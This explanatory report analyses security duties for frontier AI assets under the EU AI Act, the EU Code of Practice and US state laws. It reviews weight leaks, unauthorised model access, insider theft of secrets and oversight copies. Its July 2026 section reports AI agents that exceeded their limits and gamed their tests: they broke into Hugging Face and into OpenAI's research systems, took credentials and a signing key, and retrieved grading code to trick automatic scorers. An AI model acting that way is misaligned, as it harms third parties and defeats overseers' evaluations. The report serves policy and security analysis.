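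The glossary adds that such comparisons concern a single version of each model, so a company cannot exempt a powerful version by pointing to a weaker one. But this rule may exempt early checkpoints of a future frontier model. Halfway through training, a checkpoint might perform worse than the best open-weight model, but a well-equipped thief could continue the training and produce a much better model. The commitment to protect a model throughout its lifecycle supports covering such checkpoints, and a careful company would do so.

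The exemption makes the least sense for tampering. If an attacker planted a backdoor in a weaker model that banks or hospitals used, those users would still be running a corrupted model, even though a better open-weight model existed. Yet the exemption removes all of Commitment 6, including the checks on training data, not just the protections against theft.

An exempt model may still fall under Article 55, because the Code cannot amend the Act. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission would find it awkward to penalise a company for using an exemption in a code it had endorsed, but it could more easily object if the company had interpreted "inferior" too broadly or ignored an obvious risk of tampering.

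### Providers that did not sign, and enforcement

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI among the first signatories. Meta had announced that it would not sign.

Article 55 still binds Meta. Under its second paragraph, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The provider does not have to copy Appendix 4, but officials will compare its measures with the Code and may also refer to Recital 115. A non-signatory is therefore less certain than a signatory about which assets it must protect, and these might include algorithms. It is also not entitled to the open-weight exemption, which appears only in the Code.

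A harmonised standard could change the list again by restoring algorithms and training code, which the Code leaves out. Once a standard is published, providers that comply with it will be legally presumed to meet the duties it covers, a presumption that compliance with the Code does not give them.

The Commission can now enforce these duties. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can examine a signatory's security before a theft occurs, because each signatory must send it a report explaining its security measures and justifying any default measure it replaced. Article 55 requires officials to keep the information they obtain, including trade secrets, confidential. The Office could therefore question a company about its data centres, or persuade it to improve them, without the public knowing.

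## Attacks on model weights and on training and serving systems

The three state laws name only one asset, model weights, and most of the detailed security measures in the EU Code also concern weights. Lawmakers had good reasons to start with them, but the best-documented attacks of 2026 reached other assets.

### Why weights come first

A model's weights are a small set of files, so a developer can list every copy, keep the copies on a few guarded machines and log who opens them. Weights are also easy to define in a statute, and an investigator who finds a suspicious file can compare it with the original.

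*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, describes a model's weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and calls them a developer's "crown jewels". Yet a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fits on a 2-terabyte portable drive. To run one copy at that size, a thief would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for pre-training.

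Weight theft is also permanent because a company cannot recall the stolen copy, whereas it can restore a deleted file from a backup or rebuild an infected server.

That last argument also applies to a stolen training method, because nobody can make a rival forget it. The main practical difference is that a developer can realistically restrict access to its weights, but researchers have to know the methods to do their jobs. So the case for protecting weights first depends partly on how easy they are to guard and partly on how much harm their theft would cause.

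RAND's study was the first detailed attempt to work out what protecting model weights would require. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes 38 distinct routes by which an attacker might get the weights. The study estimates how feasible each route is for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced governments, and sets out five levels of security. Many of the routes go through other assets, such as an employee's credentials or a supplier's software.

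Later work has extended RAND's 2024 study to more assets. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept its five levels for weights and added five parallel levels for training methods, with 44 routes of attack. They suggest that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and only level 2 on methods if it thought attackers were more likely to target the weights. But the new levels build on the old ones, because protecting a method starts with protecting the models that use it. RAND's 2026 design for inference data centres adds users' data. The state laws, the first of which passed in 2025, still cover only model weights.

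### How long it takes to copy a model

Weight files are also large, which helps defenders because copying them takes time. But an intruder could still copy the 2 terabytes in the example above overnight. At one gigabit per second, a speed that many home connections now reach, copying those 16 trillion bits takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

If outgoing data were limited to 10 kilobytes a second, as in the earlier example, the same copy would take more than six years. The thief would have to stay hidden all that time, and the developer would probably have replaced the model long before the copy was finished.

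Compression weakens this defence. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who try to sneak weights out of a data centre. These attackers can compress the weights heavily because they only need a copy they can unpack later, not one that runs well straight away. If compression shrank the model to a sixteenth of its size, or 125 gigabytes, copying it would take less than five months at 10 kilobytes per second and 17 minutes at one gigabit per second.

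The limit must also be high enough to let the model's answers through. Suppose one running copy of the model writes 10,000 tokens a second across all its users, at about four bytes per token. That is 40 kilobytes a second, and a 2-terabyte model would take about 19 months to send out at that rate. A service with a hundred such copies sends out 4 megabytes a second, enough to transfer the whole model in six days. A limit on each machine is therefore much more useful than one on the whole service.

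These limits do little to protect smaller assets. In the July 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents downloaded a private file of 731 megabytes, less than 1/2,000 the size of the model in the example. A monitor that looks for terabytes of outgoing data will not detect a file of that size, or a password, which is a few dozen bytes.

OpenAI has since adopted defences of this kind in its research clusters. According to its technical report on the incidents, approved network connections now have "volumetric detection" (monitoring for unusual amounts of data) and other checks for exfiltration. The company aims to leave few or no routes out of a cluster, even for an intruder who controls all of it. The EU Code requires developers to limit outgoing data, whereas the state laws only let them describe such limits.

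### Two leaks of weights

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta sent takedown notices, but these could not remove the copies people had already made.

None of the four laws would cover LLaMA today. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 5.5×10^23 operations, roughly 1/180 of the threshold in the state laws and 1/18 of the European one.

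If the model had been large enough, and if weights shared only with approved researchers still count as "unreleased", Meta would have had to describe how it stopped recipients from passing the files on, because leaking them would have been an unauthorised transfer.

The second leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an old Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

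This model was almost certainly also below every threshold. Llama 2 took about 8.4×10^23 operations by the same rule of thumb, so Mistral would have had to add more than ten times that amount to reach even the European threshold. But the leaked file was a compressed copy held by a customer, and the state laws are unclear on both compressed copies and copies that customers hold. Guarding only the original files in the developer's own data centres would not have prevented the leak.

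In the Mistral case, and apparently in Meta's, the weights leaked through people who had received them with permission, not through a break-in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025. The security incidents that drew the most attention in 2026 involved the use of private models, internal messages and research systems, but no confirmed copying of a frontier model's weights.

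### Using a private model without copying it

In spring 2026, a small group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had offered only to selected companies for testing. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says the group used information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a training-data company, and access that one member had through contract work. The group used the model but did not steal the whole model.

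Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* concluded that Anthropic's security did not seem good enough to protect dangerous capabilities. This conclusion is fair for access to the model but weaker for the weights, which a company would normally keep behind different controls from those that give testers access.

The state laws would not have covered this incident, even if Mythos took more than 10^26 operations to train, because the clause covers modification and transfer, and the group did neither. The EU duty fits much better, because Commitment 6 of the Code covers unauthorised access as well as theft. It would apply if Anthropic had put Mythos on the EU market, which is debatable because only a few chosen companies could test the model.

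Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that an internal menu accidentally went live in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and briefly let some paying customers run GPT-5.5 and other models that OpenAI had not launched. The customers had no access to the weights, so the state clause is again irrelevant. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act, however, lists accidental leaks and unauthorised releases among the threats a provider should consider.

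In both cases, the developer could end the access within hours or days by changing a setting or cancelling an account. This is the best argument for leaving unauthorised use out of a law that covers only the gravest risks. It holds as long as the developer notices quickly and the user does nothing terrible in the meantime. The second condition becomes harder to rely on as models get better at hacking.

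### Suppliers, internal messages and sabotaged training

The Mythos case began partly at a supplier, and developers have many suppliers. None of the four laws requires a company like Mercor to protect what it knows about its customers' models. Under the state laws, a developer would not have to mention its data suppliers unless those suppliers could access the weights. The EU Code's checks on contractors and training data don't require a supplier to keep anything secret.

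In October 2026, outside security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging service, through weaknesses in other companies' products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called this the scariest hack of the period, but noted that most of the important hacks were the work of testers and other well-meaning hackers and so had done little damage. A company's internal messages can contain training methods, and employees sometimes paste passwords into them. The state laws don't cover these messages, and the EU Code protects them only through its general rules for company networks.

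Sabotage by an employee is the other threat to training systems. In the best-known case, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It denied online claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected.

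An American developer in the same position would struggle to tell whether the state clause applied. An intern is an "internal" party, but someone who interferes with a training run may never touch a saved weight file. A court could treat the interference as modification if it changed the weights of a partly trained frontier model, but probably not if it only wasted computing time.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act does cover this type of harm, because protecting a model against sabotage is ordinary cybersecurity. But it may not apply to ByteDance's model, because the company described a research project, which would probably fall under the Act's research exclusion.

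### The July 2026 incidents

The fullest public record of an attack on a frontier developer's systems is of an attack on OpenAI by its own AI agents. OpenAI was giving them a hacking test called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off to measure what they could do. The agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, did the rest.

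The agents ran their own commands on 41 servers at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and messaging service. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and altered one repository, but the change never reached a released product.

Most of the private data the agents accessed seems to have been test material. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the only customer assets they accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, in five datasets. The attackers wanted evaluation material, which none of the four laws names as an asset. METR and the research group Redwood Research, which studied the agents' behaviour, said that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to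 learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The damage could have been much wider, because Hugging Face distributes open-weight models to companies around the world. Someone who altered a popular model could have reached every company that downloaded it afterwards. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and that it had checked its published software and found it clean.

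None of the four laws would have required Hugging Face to secure any of this. Hosting other companies' models doesn't make it a frontier developer or a provider, and the weights on its public pages have already been released. The laws require developers to protect their frontier models from theft, but they don't cover the platforms where most people download models.

**At OpenAI**, agents reached several parts of the company's research systems over about three weeks:

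- Between 26 June and 4 July, they took administrator control of a service that supplies software packages to models under test. They created their own accounts on it and eventually overloaded it until it stopped working.
- From 9 July, they replaced a trusted piece of test software in that service with a version they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran the substitute.
- By 13 July, they had taken the service's signing key, with which they could issue themselves new administrator credentials.
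- On 19 July, they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and to tokens for the systems that store OpenAI's secrets and manage its cloud accounts.

On the same day, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to a company account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The changes affected only a test, but developers rely on such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. Someone who can change the settings could make a dangerous model look harmless without altering its weights.

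OpenAI does not list weights among the things the agents took. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the incidents did not affect customer data and that the cluster supported the company's virtual machines, the isolated computers on which models carry out their actions. These machines need not be near the chips that hold the weights, so it is unclear whether a human spy with the same access could have gone on to steal a model.

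The state clause does not cover software packages, signing keys, evaluation settings or grading code, because they are not parameters. California's act, the only one of the three then in force, could have covered these assets only through the other framework items.

The EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, covers more of it through its rules on sandboxes, accounts and intruder detection. OpenAI's safeguards in all three areas failed to some extent, at least for a while. The Code covers grading code only through its general network protections.

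Whether Article 55 applied depends on which model the systems served. It covers the systems for GPT-5.6 Sol because that model is on the market, but OpenAI could argue that a prototype it never meant to sell falls under the research exclusion. The model behind the evaluation changes of 19 July is a harder case, because OpenAI says it belonged to the same family as Astra, its next product, but had different post-training. If the two came from the same pre-training run, the Commission's guidelines might treat them as versions of one model, and OpenAI would have had to protect both. In any case, the Commission could not yet impose fines in July.

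The prototype's own weights were unreleased in every sense, so the state clause would have covered them if training took more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did. By 23 July, OpenAI had responded to the incidents by shutting down the jobs that used this family of models and locking down the weights. It later moved the saved checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

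On 29 July, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family still in use, so the company apparently did not have a complete list of running copies when it began the lockdown. The EU Code requires a registry of copies, which would have been useful here, but the state laws have no equivalent requirement.

| Incident | What people or agents reached | State laws | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
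| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights shared with researchers | Right asset, but model too small | Right asset, but model too small |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's compressed copy | Right asset, but model too small | Right asset, but model almost certainly too small |
| ByteDance, 2024 | A training run | Only if the sabotage modified a frontier model's weights | Yes for a covered model, but probably not for a research project |
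| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Use of a private model | No | Yes, if the model was on the EU market |
| Codex menu, 2026 | Use of unlaunched models | No | Yes, for models that count as being on the market |
| Anthropic's Slack, 2026 | Internal messages | No | Only through the Code's general network rules |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Credentials, private code and test solutions | No | No |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | A research cluster, credentials, evaluation settings and grading code | No | Partly, depending on the model |

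The table applies each law as if it had been in force at the time and had covered the company concerned.

### What the public record leaves out

Of the eight incidents in the table, only the two leaks involved copies of weights, and both leaked models were small by current standards. This does not show that few people have tried to steal larger models.

The two leaks became known because somebody posted the files for anyone to download. A government or competitor that stole a frontier model would have good reason to run it secretly on its own machines. The absence of further leaks is therefore decent evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model and given it away, but little evidence that no government or competitor has stolen one for its own use.

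Developers may also fail to notice a theft. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Forlini reports that investigators counted about 1,200 agents exchanging some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joining the attack. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to hide from human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders. A monitoring tool had raised an alert as early as 27 June, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

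A careful spy would probably have been harder to catch than these agents. But the agents were working in a research environment where strange behaviour was normal, and developers may monitor their weight storage more closely than these tests. OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring since. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer missed a large intrusion in one part of its systems, but weaker evidence that it would miss one where it stores its model weights.

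A company that detects a theft may keep it private. Hugging Face had already published its account when OpenAI discovered its own role, and an outside victim was bound to learn more. But if someone copies a developer's weights, the developer may be the only victim and the only one who knows. The state laws don't require the developer to report the theft unless someone dies or is injured, and a company that wants to reassure investors and customers has a reason to say nothing.

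Outsiders can seldom check what companies disclose. OpenAI was unusually open in letting two METR employees and a Redwood researcher work at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. But Forlini reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of how agents took over a research cluster on 19 July.

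The lack of confirmed thefts of frontier model weights is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose attackers had stolen weights five times, and each theft independently had a 20 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that none of the five would be known is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. If each theft had a 60 percent chance of becoming public, that figure would be 0.4^5, or about 1 percent, and the lack of confirmed cases would be strong evidence that there had not been five thefts. Nobody knows the real rate of disclosure, but 20 percent seems closer to the truth than 60 percent for theft by an intelligence service. Failed attempts are even more likely to go unreported, since the company has lost nothing and has little to explain.

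The record may exaggerate other kinds of incident relative to the theft of model weights. The press follows AI companies so closely that it reported a brief menu error, but the secret copying of a weight file would not make the news.

A more reassuring explanation for the lack of known thefts is that some attackers have an easier option. In September 2026, US security agencies warned that six Chinese companies had extracted abilities from leading American models by querying them on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A competitor that can get much of what it wants that way has less reason to risk a break-in. This doesn't apply to an attacker who wants an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, because the public interface offers neither.

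## Algorithmic secrets, source code and research findings

A company that already trains large models may benefit more from a rival's methods than from the rival's weights, because it can apply the methods to every later model. The four laws let developers keep such methods from the public, but none lists them among the assets developers must secure.

### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

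A training recipe is a set of choices about how to train a model, such as how large to make it and how much data to use. For years, developers across the industry followed a rule called Kaplan scaling (after Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic), which made models too large for the amount of training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on LessWrong, describes the switch to "Chinchilla-optimal" scaling in 2022 as the correction of that one mistake. Google DeepMind published the new rule, but a company could have kept it secret, even though it fits in one sentence: use roughly 20 tokens of training data per parameter.

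A data mixture is the share of each kind of material, such as computer code or mathematics, in the training data. The shares fit in a short table, even though the data itself fills enormous storage systems. Working out the shares can take many small training runs.

Efficiency methods get the same result with less computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, developers divide parts of the network into "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them, so most of the model is not used for any given token.

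A record of the ideas that failed is also worth stealing, because it saves a rival from testing them.

Limits on outgoing data could delay the copying of a large model for years, but they are useless for a secret that can be described on one page. Even at 10 kilobytes a second, copying a 5-kilobyte page would take half a second.

The larger difficulty is that researchers need to know the methods. They discuss them in meetings, write them into code and argue about them in chat channels. When a researcher leaves for a competitor, the company can take back the laptop but not what the researcher remembers. It may also be unable to show theft, since the competitor could have had the same idea independently.

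A page of stolen notes is not always enough to reproduce a method. Making the method work across thousands of chips takes a good deal of engineering that may not be written down, and a thief without experienced staff could struggle to repeat that work.

### What the methods are worth

Researchers usually measure the value of a method by how much computing it saves. Anthropic has called such improvements "compute multipliers" (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). A model's "effective compute" is the multiplier times the computing used to train it, so a method with a multiplier of 2 is worth as much as doubling the number of chips.

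The older estimate of about 2.8-fold a year stops in 2023 and concentrates on pre-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked with newer models. A single benchmark is a poor measure over several years, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100 percent. They therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

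score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. By fitting all the scores at once, they could place models from different years on one scale.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the work, then compared capability with the computing used in training, to separate the effect of better methods from that of more chips. It reports that reaching the same capability takes about six times less computing each year. The comparison simplifies capability to a single number. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which would look like better methods.

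A much higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis tracks how quickly the smallest amount of computing used to reach each level of ability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60-fold. The forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

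A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe their developers used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, which made later models look like a great improvement. The commenter expected that excluding the two models would give a figure close to earlier estimates. This is a good objection if the aim is to measure progress among the most efficient developers.

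MIRI's figure measures how fast everyone catches up, including through published research, so it also doesn't show that secrets are worth more than other estimates suggest. If outsiders can soon match last year's best model with a sixteenth of the computing, last year's secret methods are worth little to a thief.

Kaplan's December 2026 statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent capability growth fits the sixfold estimate better than the older 2.8-fold one. If training compute grows fivefold a year, methods contribute about 39 percent of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, if they improve 2.8-fold a year, and about 53 percent if they improve sixfold. The share would be higher for a company whose compute grew more slowly, which may be true of Anthropic, given how many of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations.

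Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so doubling research labour without adding chips speeds up progress by only 46 percent. The exponents are rough assumptions, but research needs computing as well as labour, so someone who steals a finished result saves both the researchers' time and the computing used for all the experiments behind it.

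How much a thief gains also depends on how many chips the thief has. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers in which a mixture-of-experts design saves only about 10 percent on a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Large competitors and governments would therefore gain the most from stealing such methods.

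Developers' behaviour is further evidence that they consider this information valuable. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies also redact information for other reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment, and outsiders can't verify the reason given here. But METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, which makes it less likely that Anthropic was mainly hiding bad news.

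Companies sometimes change their minds about what has to stay secret. According to 机器之心, pretraining loss curves, which show how well a company's successive models predict text, had long been among the labs' most sensitive data. OpenAI published its curve on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed two weeks later. The curves show how good a company's methods are but don't disclose the methods themselves.

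### Known thefts and leaks

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes how Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. According to the 2024 indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Monitoring limited to large transfers or copies of the original files would probably have missed this.

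The material covered the design of Google's own chips and network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training models, but not the models themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

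In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew the theft would benefit China's government. The judge called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

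Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years. Ding is appealing. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor.

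Over almost a year, even a feeble attempt succeeded in getting the documents out of Google, one of the world's most experienced technology companies. That is a worrying sign of how such companies protect their documents, although Google may have improved its security since 2023. The case is much less informative about damage, since there is no public evidence that anybody built the supercomputer.

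In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technologies but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report.

OpenAI told its staff and board about the theft in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no user or partner data, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. Verdict's *Hacker stole OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023* reports that executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the FBI had no chance to check. The public learned of the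 theft more than a year later, only because two people told a newspaper.

In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that Li took confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI too. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed the case against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The judge did not let xAI amend its complaint again. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former staff.

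The ruling shows how hard it is for a company to use the courts against a competitor once an employee has left, because the competitor holds the evidence of what it knew and used. The ruling does not settle whether Li took anything.

**Source code.** At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, in a routine software update. The company blamed human error and said the release exposed no customer data or credentials. The code showed how the tool instructs and manages the model, and it revealed features Anthropic had not announced. The release did not include weights or training code, so competitors learned more about the product than about the science behind it. Anthropic could not recall the copies people had already made, a problem that also applies to leaked weights.

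OpenAI's agents also took private source code in the July incidents. Source code can be harder to keep secret than research notes because developers have to ship some of it to customers and share much of the rest with their engineers and, increasingly, with AI agents.

### Findings made by AI systems

Some research findings are dangerous in themselves. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. They had found weaknesses with the help of their models and reported them to the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

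A finding like this differs from a training method in two ways that matter for the law. Depending on the weakness, a thief may not need a large cluster of chips to use the finding. Its theft would also mainly harm people who rely on the encryption, whereas the theft of a training method first harms the developer. The developer therefore has a weaker commercial reason to protect the finding.

The companies have to protect both the model and the written result, because someone with full access to the model might be able to find the weakness again. Securing the weights helps prevent this, but it doesn't protect a report stored in an ordinary document folder.

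AI systems also make an increasing share of the discoveries that improve AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. This could make secrets easier to guard, because fewer people may know a method that an AI agent discovered, and an agent does not resign and join a competitor. It could also make them harder to guard, because an agent's work leaves long written records of what it tried, what failed and why. Someone who copied those records could learn more than any single employee could remember.

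### Whether any of the four laws protects these assets

The state clause on weights does not cover methods, code or findings. It does not cover even a list of hyperparameters, because developers choose those numbers and training does not adjust them. The other framework items would not reliably protect these assets either. For example, if a thief used a stolen document to break an encryption system, the attack would not count as a catastrophic risk under the acts because it would not involve any action by a frontier model.

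The EU AI Act's recitals mention algorithms, but the security chapter of the Code of Practice covers them only through its general protections for a company's network. The closest thing to a specific duty is in the transparency chapter. The Act requires providers to document their training methods and main design choices, and the Code text reproduced by Zacherl commits signatories to ensuring the "quality, security, and integrity" of that documentation. The detailed measure requires signatories to protect the documentation from unintended alterations and keep old versions for ten years, but only encourages them to follow established protocols and technical standards for security. It does not cover the research notes and code that the documentation summarises.

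The state laws would therefore not require a developer in Google's position today to stop an engineer from copying thousands of pages about its supercomputers. The EU Code would require the developer to have reasonable network security, but not necessarily to run a background check on the engineer.

A developer that suffered an intrusion like OpenAI's in 2023 would still not have to report it to a state, because the only reportable theft is theft of weights. A signatory to the EU Code might have to report it, but only if design discussions count as "associated assets" of the weights.

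The state laws recognise that developers have trade secrets. The text from the Illinois General Assembly allows a developer to redact them from its published documents. Officials must strongly consider risks to trade secrets before passing incident reports to other parts of government, and must leave information that would compromise them out of their own yearly reports. These rules cover what developers and officials disclose, not whether developers protect the secrets from theft.

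The laws require companies to keep some sensitive documents but do not regulate how they store them. A developer in Illinois must keep the text it redacts. It must also keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

Developers must describe and justify each redaction, but the public may not learn very much from these explanations. METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information they removed. Those redactions were made under a private agreement rather than a statute, but a company would face the same problem when describing redactions to its framework.

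### Copies held by regulators, auditors and evaluators

Oversight creates additional copies of sensitive information. A regulator or auditor who checks a developer's security may then hold a description of its training methods, latest capabilities and security weaknesses. A thief might find that description more useful than a single stolen method.

The EU has the clearest rules. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep trade secrets confidential and to protect what they receive with adequate and effective cybersecurity measures. They may request only what is strictly necessary and must delete it once they no longer need it. These rules apply to the AI Office, which receives a safety and security report on each signatory's model and can request documentation of the model's training.

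State officials receive less information. In California and Illinois, large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Officials must protect these summaries from unauthorised access and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The Illinois act also exempts incident reports and employee reports from public records requests, but it does not similarly require officials to secure them against hackers. Other state rules on government computer systems may apply.

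The Illinois auditors will probably see the most, because their access could extend to internal security records. The act does not directly require them to protect this material. It says that a developer "may impose security protocols", such as requiring auditors to review documents on its premises and banning notes or copies. If a developer imposed no such rules and an auditor lost a laptop containing its records, neither would clearly have broken the act. General auditing standards, which the auditor must follow, would provide some protection because they normally require confidentiality.

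Developers have strong reasons to impose strict rules, so the greater danger is that they will make them too strict, for instance by banning notes when an auditor has to compare hundreds of documents. Illinois also requires auditors to have experience working with frontier AI safety experts. There are few such people, and many have worked for a developer or may want to.

The act gives state officials access to the auditor's report only "with redactions". This reduces the number of places from which the redacted information could be stolen. It also means the attorney general may have to rely on an auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

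| Who holds the copy | What it may contain | Who must protect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office and other authorities | Training methods, design choices and security measures | The authority, under Article 78 |
| State agencies in California and Illinois | Summaries of risks from internal use | The agency, and in Illinois also the attorney general |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Unredacted published documents and internal records | The auditor, if the developer imposes security rules, and under general auditing standards |
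| Outside evaluators working by agreement | Unredacted risk reports and internal data | The evaluator, under its agreement with the developer |

Evaluators already hold such material. When METR reviewed a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and other documents. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. None of the four laws requires developers to give evaluators this access, so how well evaluators protect what they learn will depend mostly on their contracts and habits.

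### Whether the law should require protection

The argument for requiring developers to protect their methods is that laws protecting weights aim to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, and stolen methods can defeat that aim. A government with the methods and enough chips can train an equivalent model without stealing the original's weights, and can leave out the safeguards. If methods do improve sixfold each year, stealing a year of progress helps a thief as much as having six times as many chips, at least in training.

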